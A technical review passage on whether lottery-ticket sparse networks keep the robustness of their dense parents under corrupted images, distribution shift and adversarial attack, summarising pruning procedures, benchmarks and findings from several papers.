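# Robustness of winning tickets under distribution shift and adversarial attack

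## What a winning ticket is and what it means for one to be robust

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Engineers have long known that they can then delete most of the weights, often 90% of them, and recover the lost accuracy with some further training. This process, called pruning, reduces the memory and computation the network needs.

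The lottery ticket hypothesis is the conjecture that the small network left after weights are deleted from a larger one could have learned the task on its own, so long as it started from the right values. Researchers call this small network, together with its starting values, a winning ticket. They usually judge a ticket by its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered test data from the same distribution as the training data. Networks in use also encounter blurred photographs, images from unfamiliar sources and inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake. A ticket is robust to the extent that it matches the full network's performance on those inputs as well.

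### The hypothesis and the procedure behind it

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) defines a winning ticket formally. Suppose a dense (unpruned) network $f(x;\theta)$, trained from random starting weights $\theta_0$, reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration $j$, with test accuracy $a$. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Training only the weights that the mask keeps, starting from $m\odot\theta_0$ (each starting weight times its mask entry), gives a corresponding iteration $j'$ and accuracy $a'$. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that some mask exists with $j'\le j$, $a'\ge a$ and far fewer ones than there are weights. The winning ticket is the pair of this mask and the starting weights.

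To find one they use iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end of its schedule.
3. Delete the 20% of surviving weights that have the smallest absolute values, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop at the sparsity (the share of weights removed) that you want.

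The number of weights falls quickly in their smallest example, Lenet-300-100, which recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its three layers hold 784 × 300, 300 × 100 and 100 × 10 weights, or 266,200 in all. Each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights in the first two layers and 10% in the output layer, so $265{,}200\times0.8^n+1{,}000\times0.9^n$ weights remain after $n$ rounds.

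| Rounds | Weights left | Share left | How the ticket compares with the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 266,200 | 100% | (the dense network itself) |
| 1 | 213,060 | 80.0% | learns faster, and more accurate |
| 3 | 136,511 | 51.3% | faster and more accurate still |
| 7 | 56,095 | 21.1% | reaches its lowest validation loss 38% earlier, the best speed of any round |
| 9 | 35,982 | 13.5% | more than 0.3 points more accurate, about the peak |
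| 15 | 9,537 | 3.6% | back to the dense network's speed and accuracy |

The main evidence comes from a control experiment in which Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. These networks fell below the dense network's accuracy once 21.1% of the weights remained, while the tickets with their original starting weights did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. So for this network, the starting values matter as well as the pattern of connections.

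Fifteen rounds of pruning take sixteen full training runs, including the final run that trains the ticket. Pruning in a single round also finds tickets, but they learn more slowly and lose accuracy at larger sizes than those found through repeated rounds.

The original method breaks down on bigger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested it on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, using ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense network and barely above the 73.1% of a subnetwork with randomly chosen weights. They traced the failure to the randomness of training. They trained two copies of a network with the examples in different orders, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights.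 They called the network stable if the error rose by less than 2 points along that line. Highly sparse subnetworks matched the dense network only when they were stable, and at larger scale they become stable only after some training.

The remedy is to reset the surviving weights to their values at an early step $k$ instead of step 0. Epoch 5 of 90 was late enough for ResNet-50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Iteration 500 of 63,000 was late enough for the much smaller ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Frankle and colleagues prefer to call these subnetworks "matching", since they no longer start from a random initialization. Most later writers say "winning ticket" in both cases, and the difference matters little for robustness.

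The network's sparsity matters more. Frankle and colleagues found that a random mask does just as well at mild sparsity. VGG-16, a large CIFAR-10 network, still matched its dense accuracy under random pruning as long as more than 16.8% of its weights remained. A robustness result for VGG-16 at 80% sparsity is therefore weak evidence about tickets as such, because a random mask would also have matched the dense network's accuracy on clean data. It also matters where masks come from. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a more stable training method to reset large networks all the way to initialization, but concluded that these tickets could not have been found without training the dense network first. If that is right, a mask depends on the data and objective used to train the dense network, and there is no particular reason to expect it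 to suit other kinds of input.

### Other ways to get a sparse network

Much of the disagreement about robustness comes from differences in the pruning procedures researchers used. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) gives notation for three of these procedures. Let $W_g$ be the weights at epoch $g$, let $T$ be the total number of training epochs, and let $\text{TRAIN}^t(W,m,g)$ mean training the network with mask $m$ for $t$ epochs from the values $W$, following the original learning-rate schedule from epoch $g$ on. The learning rate, which is the size of each training step, usually starts high and ends low.

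| Procedure after pruning | Formula | Weights restart from | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $\text{TRAIN}^t(W_T,m,T)$ | final values | stays at its last, lowest value |
| Weight rewinding | $\text{TRAIN}^t(W_{T-t},m,T-t)$ | values from $t$ epochs before the end | repeats the last $t$ epochs of the schedule |
| Learning-rate rewinding | $\text{TRAIN}^t(W_T,m,T-t)$ | final values | repeats the last $t$ epochs of the schedule |

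Renda and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a learning rate that peaks at 0.4 and ends at 0.0004. Fine-tuning uses the final rate, so it makes tiny adjustments to a finished solution, whereas rewinding far enough back makes steps a thousand times larger and lets the surviving weights reach a different solution. On clean data, Renda and colleagues found that weight rewinding beat fine-tuning throughout and that learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding. With learning-rate rewinding, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with its number of weights cut by a factor of 5.96, or about 83% sparsity.

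Strictly speaking, learning-rate rewinding does not produce a winning ticket. It never resets the surviving weights to an early state, so its results are not evidence that the sparse network could have trained on its own. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) nonetheless treats it as a variant of iterative magnitude pruning, and robustness studies tend to group it with the ticket methods.

Gradual magnitude pruning deletes weights while the one and only training run is under way. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raise the sparsity at regular intervals, from $s_{\text{start}}$ (usually zero) to a target $s_{\text{end}}$. If $p$ is the share of the pruning period that has passed, from 0 at its start to 1 at its end, the sparsity at that moment is

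$$s(p)=s_{\text{end}}-(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,(1-p)^3$$

With a target of 90%, the network is already 79% sparse halfway through pruning. The cubic schedule removes many weights early, when many are redundant, and fewer later. The remaining weights are never reset to earlier values. On the image classifier InceptionV3, ImageNet accuracy was 78.0% at 50% sparsity, against 78.1% for the unpruned network, and fell by 3.5 points at 87.5% sparsity.

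The remaining two procedures never train the weights at all. They search for a good mask inside a network whose weights stay at their random starting values. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, call their algorithm edge-popup. Every weight $w_{uv}$, on the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, gets a score $s_{uv}$. To compute an output, the network uses only the weights with the top $k$% of scores in each layer. Selection is all-or-nothing and so has no useful gradient. The algorithm gets round this by pretending, when it works backwards from the error, that selection was the identity function, which gives the update

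$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $I_v$ the input to unit $v$, $Z_u$ the output of unit $u$ and $\alpha$ the learning rate. A connection outside the current subnetwork still receives updates, and it comes back if its score climbs high enough. Magnitude pruning of the usual kind has no such way back.

Biprop, from Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), searches over scores in the same way but also reduces every weight to its sign, so a layer stores each kept weight as $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average magnitude of the random weights that the mask keeps. Their binary subnetwork of a ResNet-18 reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, against 93.02% for a trained dense ResNet-18. The ImageNet results for both methods are harder to interpret because they don't compare the subnetwork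 with the trained version of the network that contained it, which is the comparison needed to test the ticket hypothesis. Ramanujan and colleagues matched a trained ResNet-34 with a subnetwork of the larger Wide ResNet-50, and Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's subnetwork, which reached 74.03% and beat a ResNet-34, also came from a Wide ResNet-50. Mask search can also do worse than ordinary training on small problems, as edge-popup did by a noticeable margin in mean accuracy in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025).

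In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) sort six pruning procedures into traditional (fine-tuning, gradual pruning), rewinding-based and initialization-based families. They report that the families behave differently on corrupted images.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Nobody need intend it. Fog does not know which classifier is looking at it. An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody computes against a particular model so as to make that model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast as one between averages and worst cases. For a set $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is the average

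$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

which is the accuracy one expects when nature picks the corruption. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly after the attack has picked the most damaging change within a limit.

A linear classifier shows how much robustness to random noise can differ from robustness to attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose all the classifier's weights have the same magnitude $w$, and every input shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$. If the signs of the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by roughly $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ units of $\epsilon w$. If each sign matches the sign of its weight, the shifts add up and the output moves by 3,072 units. The attack therefore moves the output about 55 times as far while changing each input by the same amount.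 A network can withstand noise and still fail under attack, so evidence of robustness to one does not establish robustness to the other.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built the standard benchmarks for corruption. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure performance on corruptions a model was not trained on. To calculate a model's mean corruption error, they sum its error on each corruption over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and average the results over all 15 corruptions. Other researchers, including most who work on pruning, report average accuracy instead.

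The corruptions are generated by software, but other benchmarks use unaltered photographs. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their builders drew new images from the same large pool of web images and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The images look much the same to people, yet classifiers lose several points of accuracy on them. ImageNet-A is much harder. Its builders gathered natural photographs of ImageNet objects and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A dense ResNet-50 therefore scores near zero on it, which makes it awkward for evaluating pruned ResNet-50s, because a pruned network that merely makes different mistakes will look like an improvement.

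### Attacks and adversarial training

Most attacks on images work under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which means no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. Attacks on text have to swap characters or words, so they need a different kind of limit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves each value by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

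$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one pulls the result back into the permitted region $x+S$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Adversarial training is the main defence. It replaces the ordinary objective with a min-max problem, in which the inner part looks for the worst permitted input and the outer part adjusts the weights to cope with it:

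$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum at every training step. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one, and iterative pruning multiplies the total by the number of rounds. FGSM takes less computation, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* that models trained with it remain vulnerable to PGD even though they resist FGSM.

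Any measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. PGD can fail because the step size is badly chosen, it runs for too few steps, or the model's gradients are uninformative, even when the model is easy to fool. For example, one variant of biprop, a method for finding sparse networks, makes both the weights and the activations binary. The sign function it uses for the activations has a true gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a naive PGD attack has no useful gradient to follow and the network would look robust.

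AutoAttack is the stricter test because it closes several of these gaps. It is a fixed set of four attacks that the evaluator does not tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions, one searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and one, the Square attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. An input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a tighter one, so it makes sense to give more weight to a claim of robust sparsity based on AutoAttack than to one based on PGD with a handful of steps.

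### Three questions that look alike

People who ask whether winning tickets are robust may mean any of three experiments, which differ in the data used to find the mask, the data used to train the final weights, and the test.

| Question | Data for finding the mask | Data for training the surviving weights | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a trained ticket hold up on shifted inputs? | original, clean | original, clean | shifted |
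| Does a mask still train well on new data? | original | new distribution | new distribution |
| Does a ticket exist under attack? | clean or attacked | usually attacked | clean and attacked |

Testing a trained ticket on CIFAR-10-C tests the weights and mask together, both obtained without the shifted data. Retraining a mask on another dataset tests only the pattern of connections and the starting values, because the weights can adapt to the new data. A mask could easily pass that test while the original trained ticket fails on the same data. This would show that the pattern is reusable, which is a weaker finding than that the ticket generalises.

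Robustness to attack needs a separate experiment because ordinary training leaves almost no robustness to compare. A dense network without adversarial training typically falls to near-zero accuracy under PGD at the usual perturbation limit, so a sparse subnetwork can match it while also having near-zero accuracy. A robust ticket is a subnetwork that, after its own training, matches the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained dense network and at least equals its accuracy under attack. Researchers can include the attack while searching for the mask, while training the remaining weights, or both, and they may or may not start from a clean ticket, which is one found by ordinary training.

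### Effective robustness

When a sparse network does worse on corrupted images, part of the loss may have nothing special to do with corruption. Models that are more accurate on clean data tend to be more accurate on shifted data, along a fairly regular curve, so a network that has lost clean accuracy should be expected to lose some corruption accuracy as well. Effective robustness is what remains after one allows for this:

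$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to a reference group of ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy. (Researchers often fit a straight line after a logit transform, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.)

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, the reference models lie on a straight line that passes through 75% corruption accuracy at 95% clean accuracy and rises 2.5 points in corruption accuracy for each additional point of clean accuracy.

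| Invented example | Clean | Corrupted | Expected from clean | Effective robustness | Drop from clean to corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 95% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 20 |
| Sparse network A | 92% | 70% | 67.5% | +2.5 | 22 |
| Sparse network B | 96% | 76% | 77.5% | −1.5 | 20 |

Network A is five points less accurate than the dense network on corrupted images but has higher effective robustness. Network B is more accurate than the dense network on corrupted images but has lower effective robustness. The last column gives a third measure, similar to the "relative" corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which subtracts a model's clean error from its corrupted error. On that measure, A is worse than the dense network and B is level with it. A could therefore be reported as more robust, less robust or less accurate than the dense network, depending on the measure used.

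None of these measures is right for every purpose. Someone choosing a network for a camera in bad weather should prefer the dense network to A, since 75% is better than 70%. Effective robustness is the better guide to whether pruning affected robustness in particular, but its value depends on the reference models used to fit $\beta$, and a fit to a few large dense networks may not apply well to small sparse ones.

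For a true winning ticket the problem mostly disappears. If the ticket and the dense network have the same clean accuracy, the $\beta$ terms cancel, and the difference in effective robustness is the difference in shifted accuracy. In practice the match is only approximate. Frankle and colleagues accept a shortfall of up to 0.2 points, and with the invented slope of 2.5, a shortfall of that size would account for half a point of corruption accuracy.

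## The case that matching clean accuracy hides lost robustness

Two networks can have the same accuracy on a clean test set and give different answers on every image outside it. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a sparse network will do well on foggy photographs or images from a new source. The same is true of dense networks, so this alone is a weak argument against pruning.

The way engineers decide when to stop pruning strengthens the argument. They delete weights until clean accuracy starts to fall, then keep the sparsest network from before the drop. If some weights matter mostly for unusual inputs, which make up a small part of any clean test set, this procedure would tend to delete them, because doing so would barely change the clean score. Whether real networks contain such weights is an empirical question. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some pruned networks beat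 their dense counterparts on corrupted images, so pruning does not always reduce robustness, but three other papers give reasons to expect a loss.

### What pruning changes on ImageNet

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 dense copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 30 more at each of several sparsities. They used Zhu and Gupta's gradual magnitude pruning, which deletes weights during a single training run. They called a test image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the label predicted most often by the 30 dense networks differed from the label predicted most often by the 30 pruned networks at a given sparsity. This definition does not depend on the true label, so the pruned networks may be right about an exemplar.

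At 90% sparsity, 5,136 of the 50,000 test images were exemplars. Most are hard for any network. Dense networks labelled 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. Eighty-five volunteers inspected 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. They judged that 43.6% of exemplars required a choice between very similar classes, such as bassinet and cradle, compared with 8.9% of other images. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of exemplars, compared with 8.9% of other images. Blur and similar defects were no more common among exemplars than among other images (13.7% compared with 14.4%).

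Some of this disagreement would arise without any pruning. Where 16 dense networks choose "cradle" and 14 choose "bassinet", another 30 dense networks could easily split the other way. Hooker and colleagues do not report a count for two groups of dense networks, but they do report a similar comparison. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely alters a network, and their 16-bit group nearly matched the dense group's accuracy (76.65% against 76.68%). Yet 2,019 images still counted as exemplars, most likely because the two groups came from separate training runs. If so, the 1,819 exemplars at 30% sparsity and the 2,193 at 50% are about what chance would produce, and only the larger counts at 70% and 90% are evidence of an effect from pruning.

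Their class-by-class results fit that reading. They tested whether each of the 1,000 classes gained or lost more accuracy than the network did overall, at a significance level that should flag about 50 classes by chance. The test flagged 58 classes in the 16-bit comparison and 68 at 30% sparsity, but 170 at 50% sparsity and 637 at 90%. On average, the losing classes lost more than the winning classes gained.

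The next table shows these counts alongside accuracy on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions and ImageNet-A's hard natural photographs. The two ImageNet-C columns are simple averages of the figures Hooker and colleagues list for twelve corruption types.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Exemplars | ImageNet-C: three noise types | ImageNet-C: nine other types | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | 43.8% | 52.9% | 0.89% |
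| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | – | – | 0.76% |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | – | – | 0.62% |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 39.9% | 50.8% | 0.51% |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 29.7% | 47.8% | 0.36% |

Noise does by far the most damage. At 90% sparsity the pruned networks lost about 14 points on the noise types and 5 points on the others, while losing 4 points on clean images. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, was the worst case: accuracy fell from 42.23% to 25.29%, a loss of 40% of what the dense networks had. (The text of the paper attributes that 40% to shot noise, but its detailed results give shot noise a loss of 30%.)

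The 60% relative drop on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a fall from about 67 correct answers to about 27 out of 7,500 images. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses, is not as close to zero, and it fell from 7.56% to 4.47%.

These results only partly support the claim that clean accuracy hides the loss of robustness. At 90% sparsity, the clean test already shows a drop of 4 points relative to the dense network. At 70%, the loss is 1.7 points on clean data, 2.0 on the nine corruptions other than noise, and 3.9 on noise. The clean loss is therefore a fair guide to the loss on most corruption types, but it understates the loss on noise by a factor of two at 70% sparsity and more than three at 90%.

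These networks were also not lottery tickets, because gradual pruning never resets the surviving weights. The results show that sparse networks can be fragile, but not whether the ticket procedure produces the same fragility.

### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, came closer to the matched-accuracy case by asking how far one can prune before a given kind of data shows a loss. Their procedure is a loop:

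1. Train a dense network to completion.
2. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights or filters (a filter is a group of weights that a network applies together across an image).
3. Retrain from the current weights, repeating the whole original schedule.
4. Go back to step 2.

In Renda and colleagues' terms this is learning-rate rewinding over the full schedule, so these are not strictly winning tickets either.

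They applied the loop to six networks on CIFAR-10 (three ResNets, a VGG16, a DenseNet and the wide, shallow WRN-16-8), two ResNets on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They chose what to delete with four rules. Weight thresholding deletes the smallest weights, while SiPP ranks weights after multiplying each one by the activation that reaches it on a few sample images. The other two rules delete whole filters. Filter thresholding ranks filters by the sum of their weights' magnitudes, and PFP extends SiPP's ranking to filters.

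Before measuring any loss, Liebenwein and colleagues checked how closely pruned networks resemble the dense network they came from, using a separately trained dense network as a control. In one test, they masked an image's pixels one at a time, always removing the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence, until 10% remained. The pixels that were enough for the original dense network to classify the image were also enough for the networks pruned from it, but not for the control. In another test, they added random noise to 1,000 images, 100 times each, and counted how often each network's label matched the original network's. The pruned networks matched more often than the control did, though less often as sparsity rose.

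One might conclude that a pruned network inherits its parent's robustness. To test this they defined the *prune potential* $P(\theta,\mathcal D)$ of a dense network with weights $\theta$ on a data distribution $\mathcal D$. It is the largest sparsity the loop can reach while the pruned network's error on $\mathcal D$ stays within a margin $\delta$ of the dense network's error on the same data:

$$P(\theta,\mathcal D)=\max\big\{\text{sparsity}\;:\;\text{err}_{\mathcal D}(\text{pruned})-\text{err}_{\mathcal D}(\text{dense})\le\delta\big\}$$

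The margin $\delta$ is 0.5 percentage points. The dense version of ResNet-20, the smallest network, mislabels 8.60% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, so a pruned version may mislabel up to 9.10%. The curve of error against sparsity stays under that limit until about 85% of the weights are gone, so the clean prune potential is about 85%. For images with Gaussian noise, the limit is 0.5 points above the dense network's own error on noisy images. The pruned networks exceed that limit at almost every sparsity, so the prune potential is close to zero. For JPEG compression, the curve looks much like the clean one.

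The table below shows the results for weight thresholding, averaged over all corruptions at the middle severity. The last two columns restate prune potential as the share of weights one has to keep.

| Network | Prune potential, clean | Prune potential, corrupted | Weights needed, clean | Weights needed, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
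| WRN-16-8 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 14.2% | 36.4% |

The best single illustration of the case against clean accuracy is that VGG16 and WRN-16-8 look identical on clean data, but on corrupted data VGG16 needs more than four times as large a share of its weights as WRN-16-8 does. Liebenwein and colleagues treat WRN-16-8 as nearly unaffected. Its prune potential falls only slightly, from 98.0% to 95.7%, but that still means keeping about twice as many weights.

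Prune potential gives the sparsity at which a network's loss of accuracy crosses a threshold, but not the size of the loss. A potential of zero could mean that every pruned network is 0.6 points worse or that every one is 20 points worse. They also computed excess error, a network's error on shifted data minus its error on clean data, and compared it between pruned and dense networks. For ResNet-20 the gap reached somewhat over 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning, and it grew with sparsity. So the fall in prune potential from 85% to 67% reflects a loss of a couple of points on an average corruption. WRN-16-8 and the ImageNet ResNet-101 showed little relation between sparsity and excess error.

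Part of the lost prune potential can be recovered. Training and retraining ResNet-20 on images altered by nine of the corruptions returned its weight prune potential to around 85%. The potential stayed much lower, or varied a lot between runs, for some of the held-out corruptions. The researchers note that the held-out corruptions came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather, digital) as the training corruptions, and they expect worse results on shifts of a different kind.

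They draw four guidelines from this:

1. Do not prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
2. Prune moderately if you know something about the likely shifts when you train and prune.
3. Prune fully only if you can account for every shift.
4. Add data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) during retraining, to raise the prune potential.

The first guideline is too strict if taken literally. Unexpected shifts may occur in nearly every use, and the alternative to a sparse network is often a small dense one, which can be worse on both clean and shifted data. In a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, a small dense network had 61.0% corruption accuracy, against 71.3% for a lottery ticket at 80% sparsity and 72.4% for the full dense network. The guideline makes more sense for someone who can afford to run the full network and is considering pruning it to save money.

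### Replacing a network already in use

That comparison comes from Kim's *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), the only one of the three papers that tests actual lottery tickets. Kim trains a dense network, prunes all but its largest weights in a single round, resets the remaining weights to their original random values and trains the sparse network. If the network started out pretrained, Kim resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values instead.

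The experiments test ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a wide ResNet (WRN-28-2) on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 as well. They also test two pretrained networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny (a modern convolutional network) and ViT-Tiny (a small image transformer), on Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, they add Flowers-102 and FGVC-Aircraft, which require telling apart similar flowers and aircraft models. A ticket counts as matching the dense network if its clean accuracy is within 1.5 points in every run, a much looser standard than Frankle and colleagues' 0.2 points.

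The setting is a company that already runs a dense network with a confidence gate. Confidence here is the probability the network assigns to its top label. If $c_D(x)$ is the dense network's confidence on input $x$, the gate accepts the label automatically when $c_D(x)\ge\tau$ and sends the image to a human reviewer otherwise. Kim sets $\tau$ so that the dense network sends the least confident 10% of validation images to review, then replaces the dense network with the ticket and leaves $\tau$ as it was. The measure of interest is how often the decision changes:

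$$\text{AcceptFlip}=\Pr\big[\mathbf 1\{c(X)\ge\tau\}\ne\mathbf 1\{c_D(X)\ge\tau\}\big]$$

where $c$ is the ticket's confidence. Tickets changed 7% to 10% of decisions. The figure was 7.3% on Flowers-102, 7.9% on Aircraft, 8.1% for ViT-Tiny on Imagenette and 9.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny on Imagenette, where the ticket was *more* accurate than the dense network.

Eight percent of all decisions is a large change when only about 10% of images went to review in the first place. If the ticket also sends 10% to review and 8.5% of decisions change, then 4.25% of all images stop going to review and another 4.25% start. More than 40% of the images that a person used to check would then go unchecked, even though the reviewers' workload stays the same.

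Kim proves that no amount of agreement on labels can rule this out. Take any dense classifier with $K$ classes and any threshold between $1/K$ and 1. For every share $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 there is another classifier that gives the same top label on every input, and therefore has the same accuracy, but changes the accept-or-review decision on exactly a share $\alpha$ of inputs. The proof is a construction:

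- Pick any set of inputs that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. (This assumes the data are continuous. With $n$ distinct test images, any multiple of $1/n$ works.)
- Reverse the dense network's decision on that set and keep it everywhere else.
- Where the new decision is "accept", give the dense network's top label a probability above $\tau$. Where it is "review", give it a probability below $\tau$ but above $1/K$.
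- Split the remaining probability evenly among the other labels. Each gets less than $1/K$, so the top label does not change.

For instance, with ten classes and a threshold of 0.6, the new classifier could give its predicted label a probability of 0.7 for "accept" and 0.5 for "review". The other nine labels would get about 0.03 or 0.06 each, respectively, so none of them is ever predicted.

This is a worst case that someone has to build on purpose. A companion result describes what happens with actual networks. For any $\varepsilon>0$,

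$$\text{AcceptFlip}\le\Pr\big[|c_D(X)-\tau|\le\varepsilon\big]+\Pr\big[|c(X)-c_D(X)|>\varepsilon\big]$$

A decision can change only if the dense network's confidence was near the threshold or the new network's confidence is very different. Small changes in confidence can therefore change many decisions when many images are near the threshold. Neither result depends on sparsity, and both also apply when comparing two dense networks.

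### Are the differences losses?

Changed decisions inconvenience whoever maintains the gate, but they are not a loss of robustness. Kim also computes a "behavioural distance" between a sparse network and the dense one, which combines up to fifteen measures (calibration, response to unfamiliar images, changed decisions, corruption accuracy and others) into one number. An improvement raises this distance as much as a deterioration does. At 50% sparsity, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 ticket had slightly better calibration and corruption accuracy than the dense network, but its distance was 0.648, where 0 means identical.

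Kim then took a pool of sparse networks with similar clean accuracy and chose the one with the smallest distance from the dense network on validation data. Its distance was lower than the ticket's, at 0.446, but so was its corruption accuracy, at 65.13% compared with 65.87%. Greater similarity to the dense network did not improve robustness here, so someone who wants robustness should measure it directly.

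Corruption accuracy is the relevant measure of lost robustness. The table shows the ticket's accuracy minus the dense network's, in percentage points. It covers the settings at 50% or 80% sparsity where Kim reports corruption accuracy and the average gap in clean accuracy was under 1.5 points.

| Setting | Sparsity | Clean difference | Corrupted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | +0.45 | +0.68 |
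| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 80% | −0.07 | +0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80% | −0.16 | −1.57 |
| Imagenette, ViT-Tiny | 50% | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 50% | −0.64 | −1.40 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-2 | 80% | −1.17 | −3.54 |

Tickets did worse than the dense network on corrupted images in four settings and at least as well in three. Sorting the rows by clean difference, as here, shows a pattern that Kim does not discuss. Every ticket that beat the dense network on clean images, or came within 0.1 points of it, also did at least as well on corrupted images, and every ticket that fell further short on clean images did worse on corrupted ones. In three of the four losses, the corrupted difference is two to three times the clean one, which may only reflect the usual tendency of less accurate networks to do worse on everything. Only the ResNet-18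 at 80% sparsity lost accuracy on corrupted images far out of proportion to its clean loss.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of corruptions. The test used two kinds of noise, brightness and contrast on CIFAR-10, but only Gaussian noise on the other datasets. Hooker et al. and Liebenwein et al. found pruned networks weakest against noise. When Kim tested the ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity on all fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the loss shrank from 1.57 to 1.15 points, with a gap in clean accuracy of 0.14 points.

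### Is sparsity the cause?

Two copies of a dense network trained from different random seeds will have similar accuracy but classify some images differently. Some of the 7% to 10% of changed decisions may therefore come from retraining rather than sparsity. A control would measure how many decisions change when a second dense network replaces the first. Kim did not run that control and says the results do not separate the effect of sparsity from "ordinary retraining churn".

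The other sparse networks in the paper provide a partial answer. The following figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity. Kim ran the comparison under two protocols, one with a lower learning rate for fine-tuning after pruning.

| Sparse network | Weights start from | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | original random values | 8.5% in both protocols |
| Ticket's mask | new random values | 8.9% |
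| Random mask with the ticket's sparsity in each layer | random values | 8.6% |
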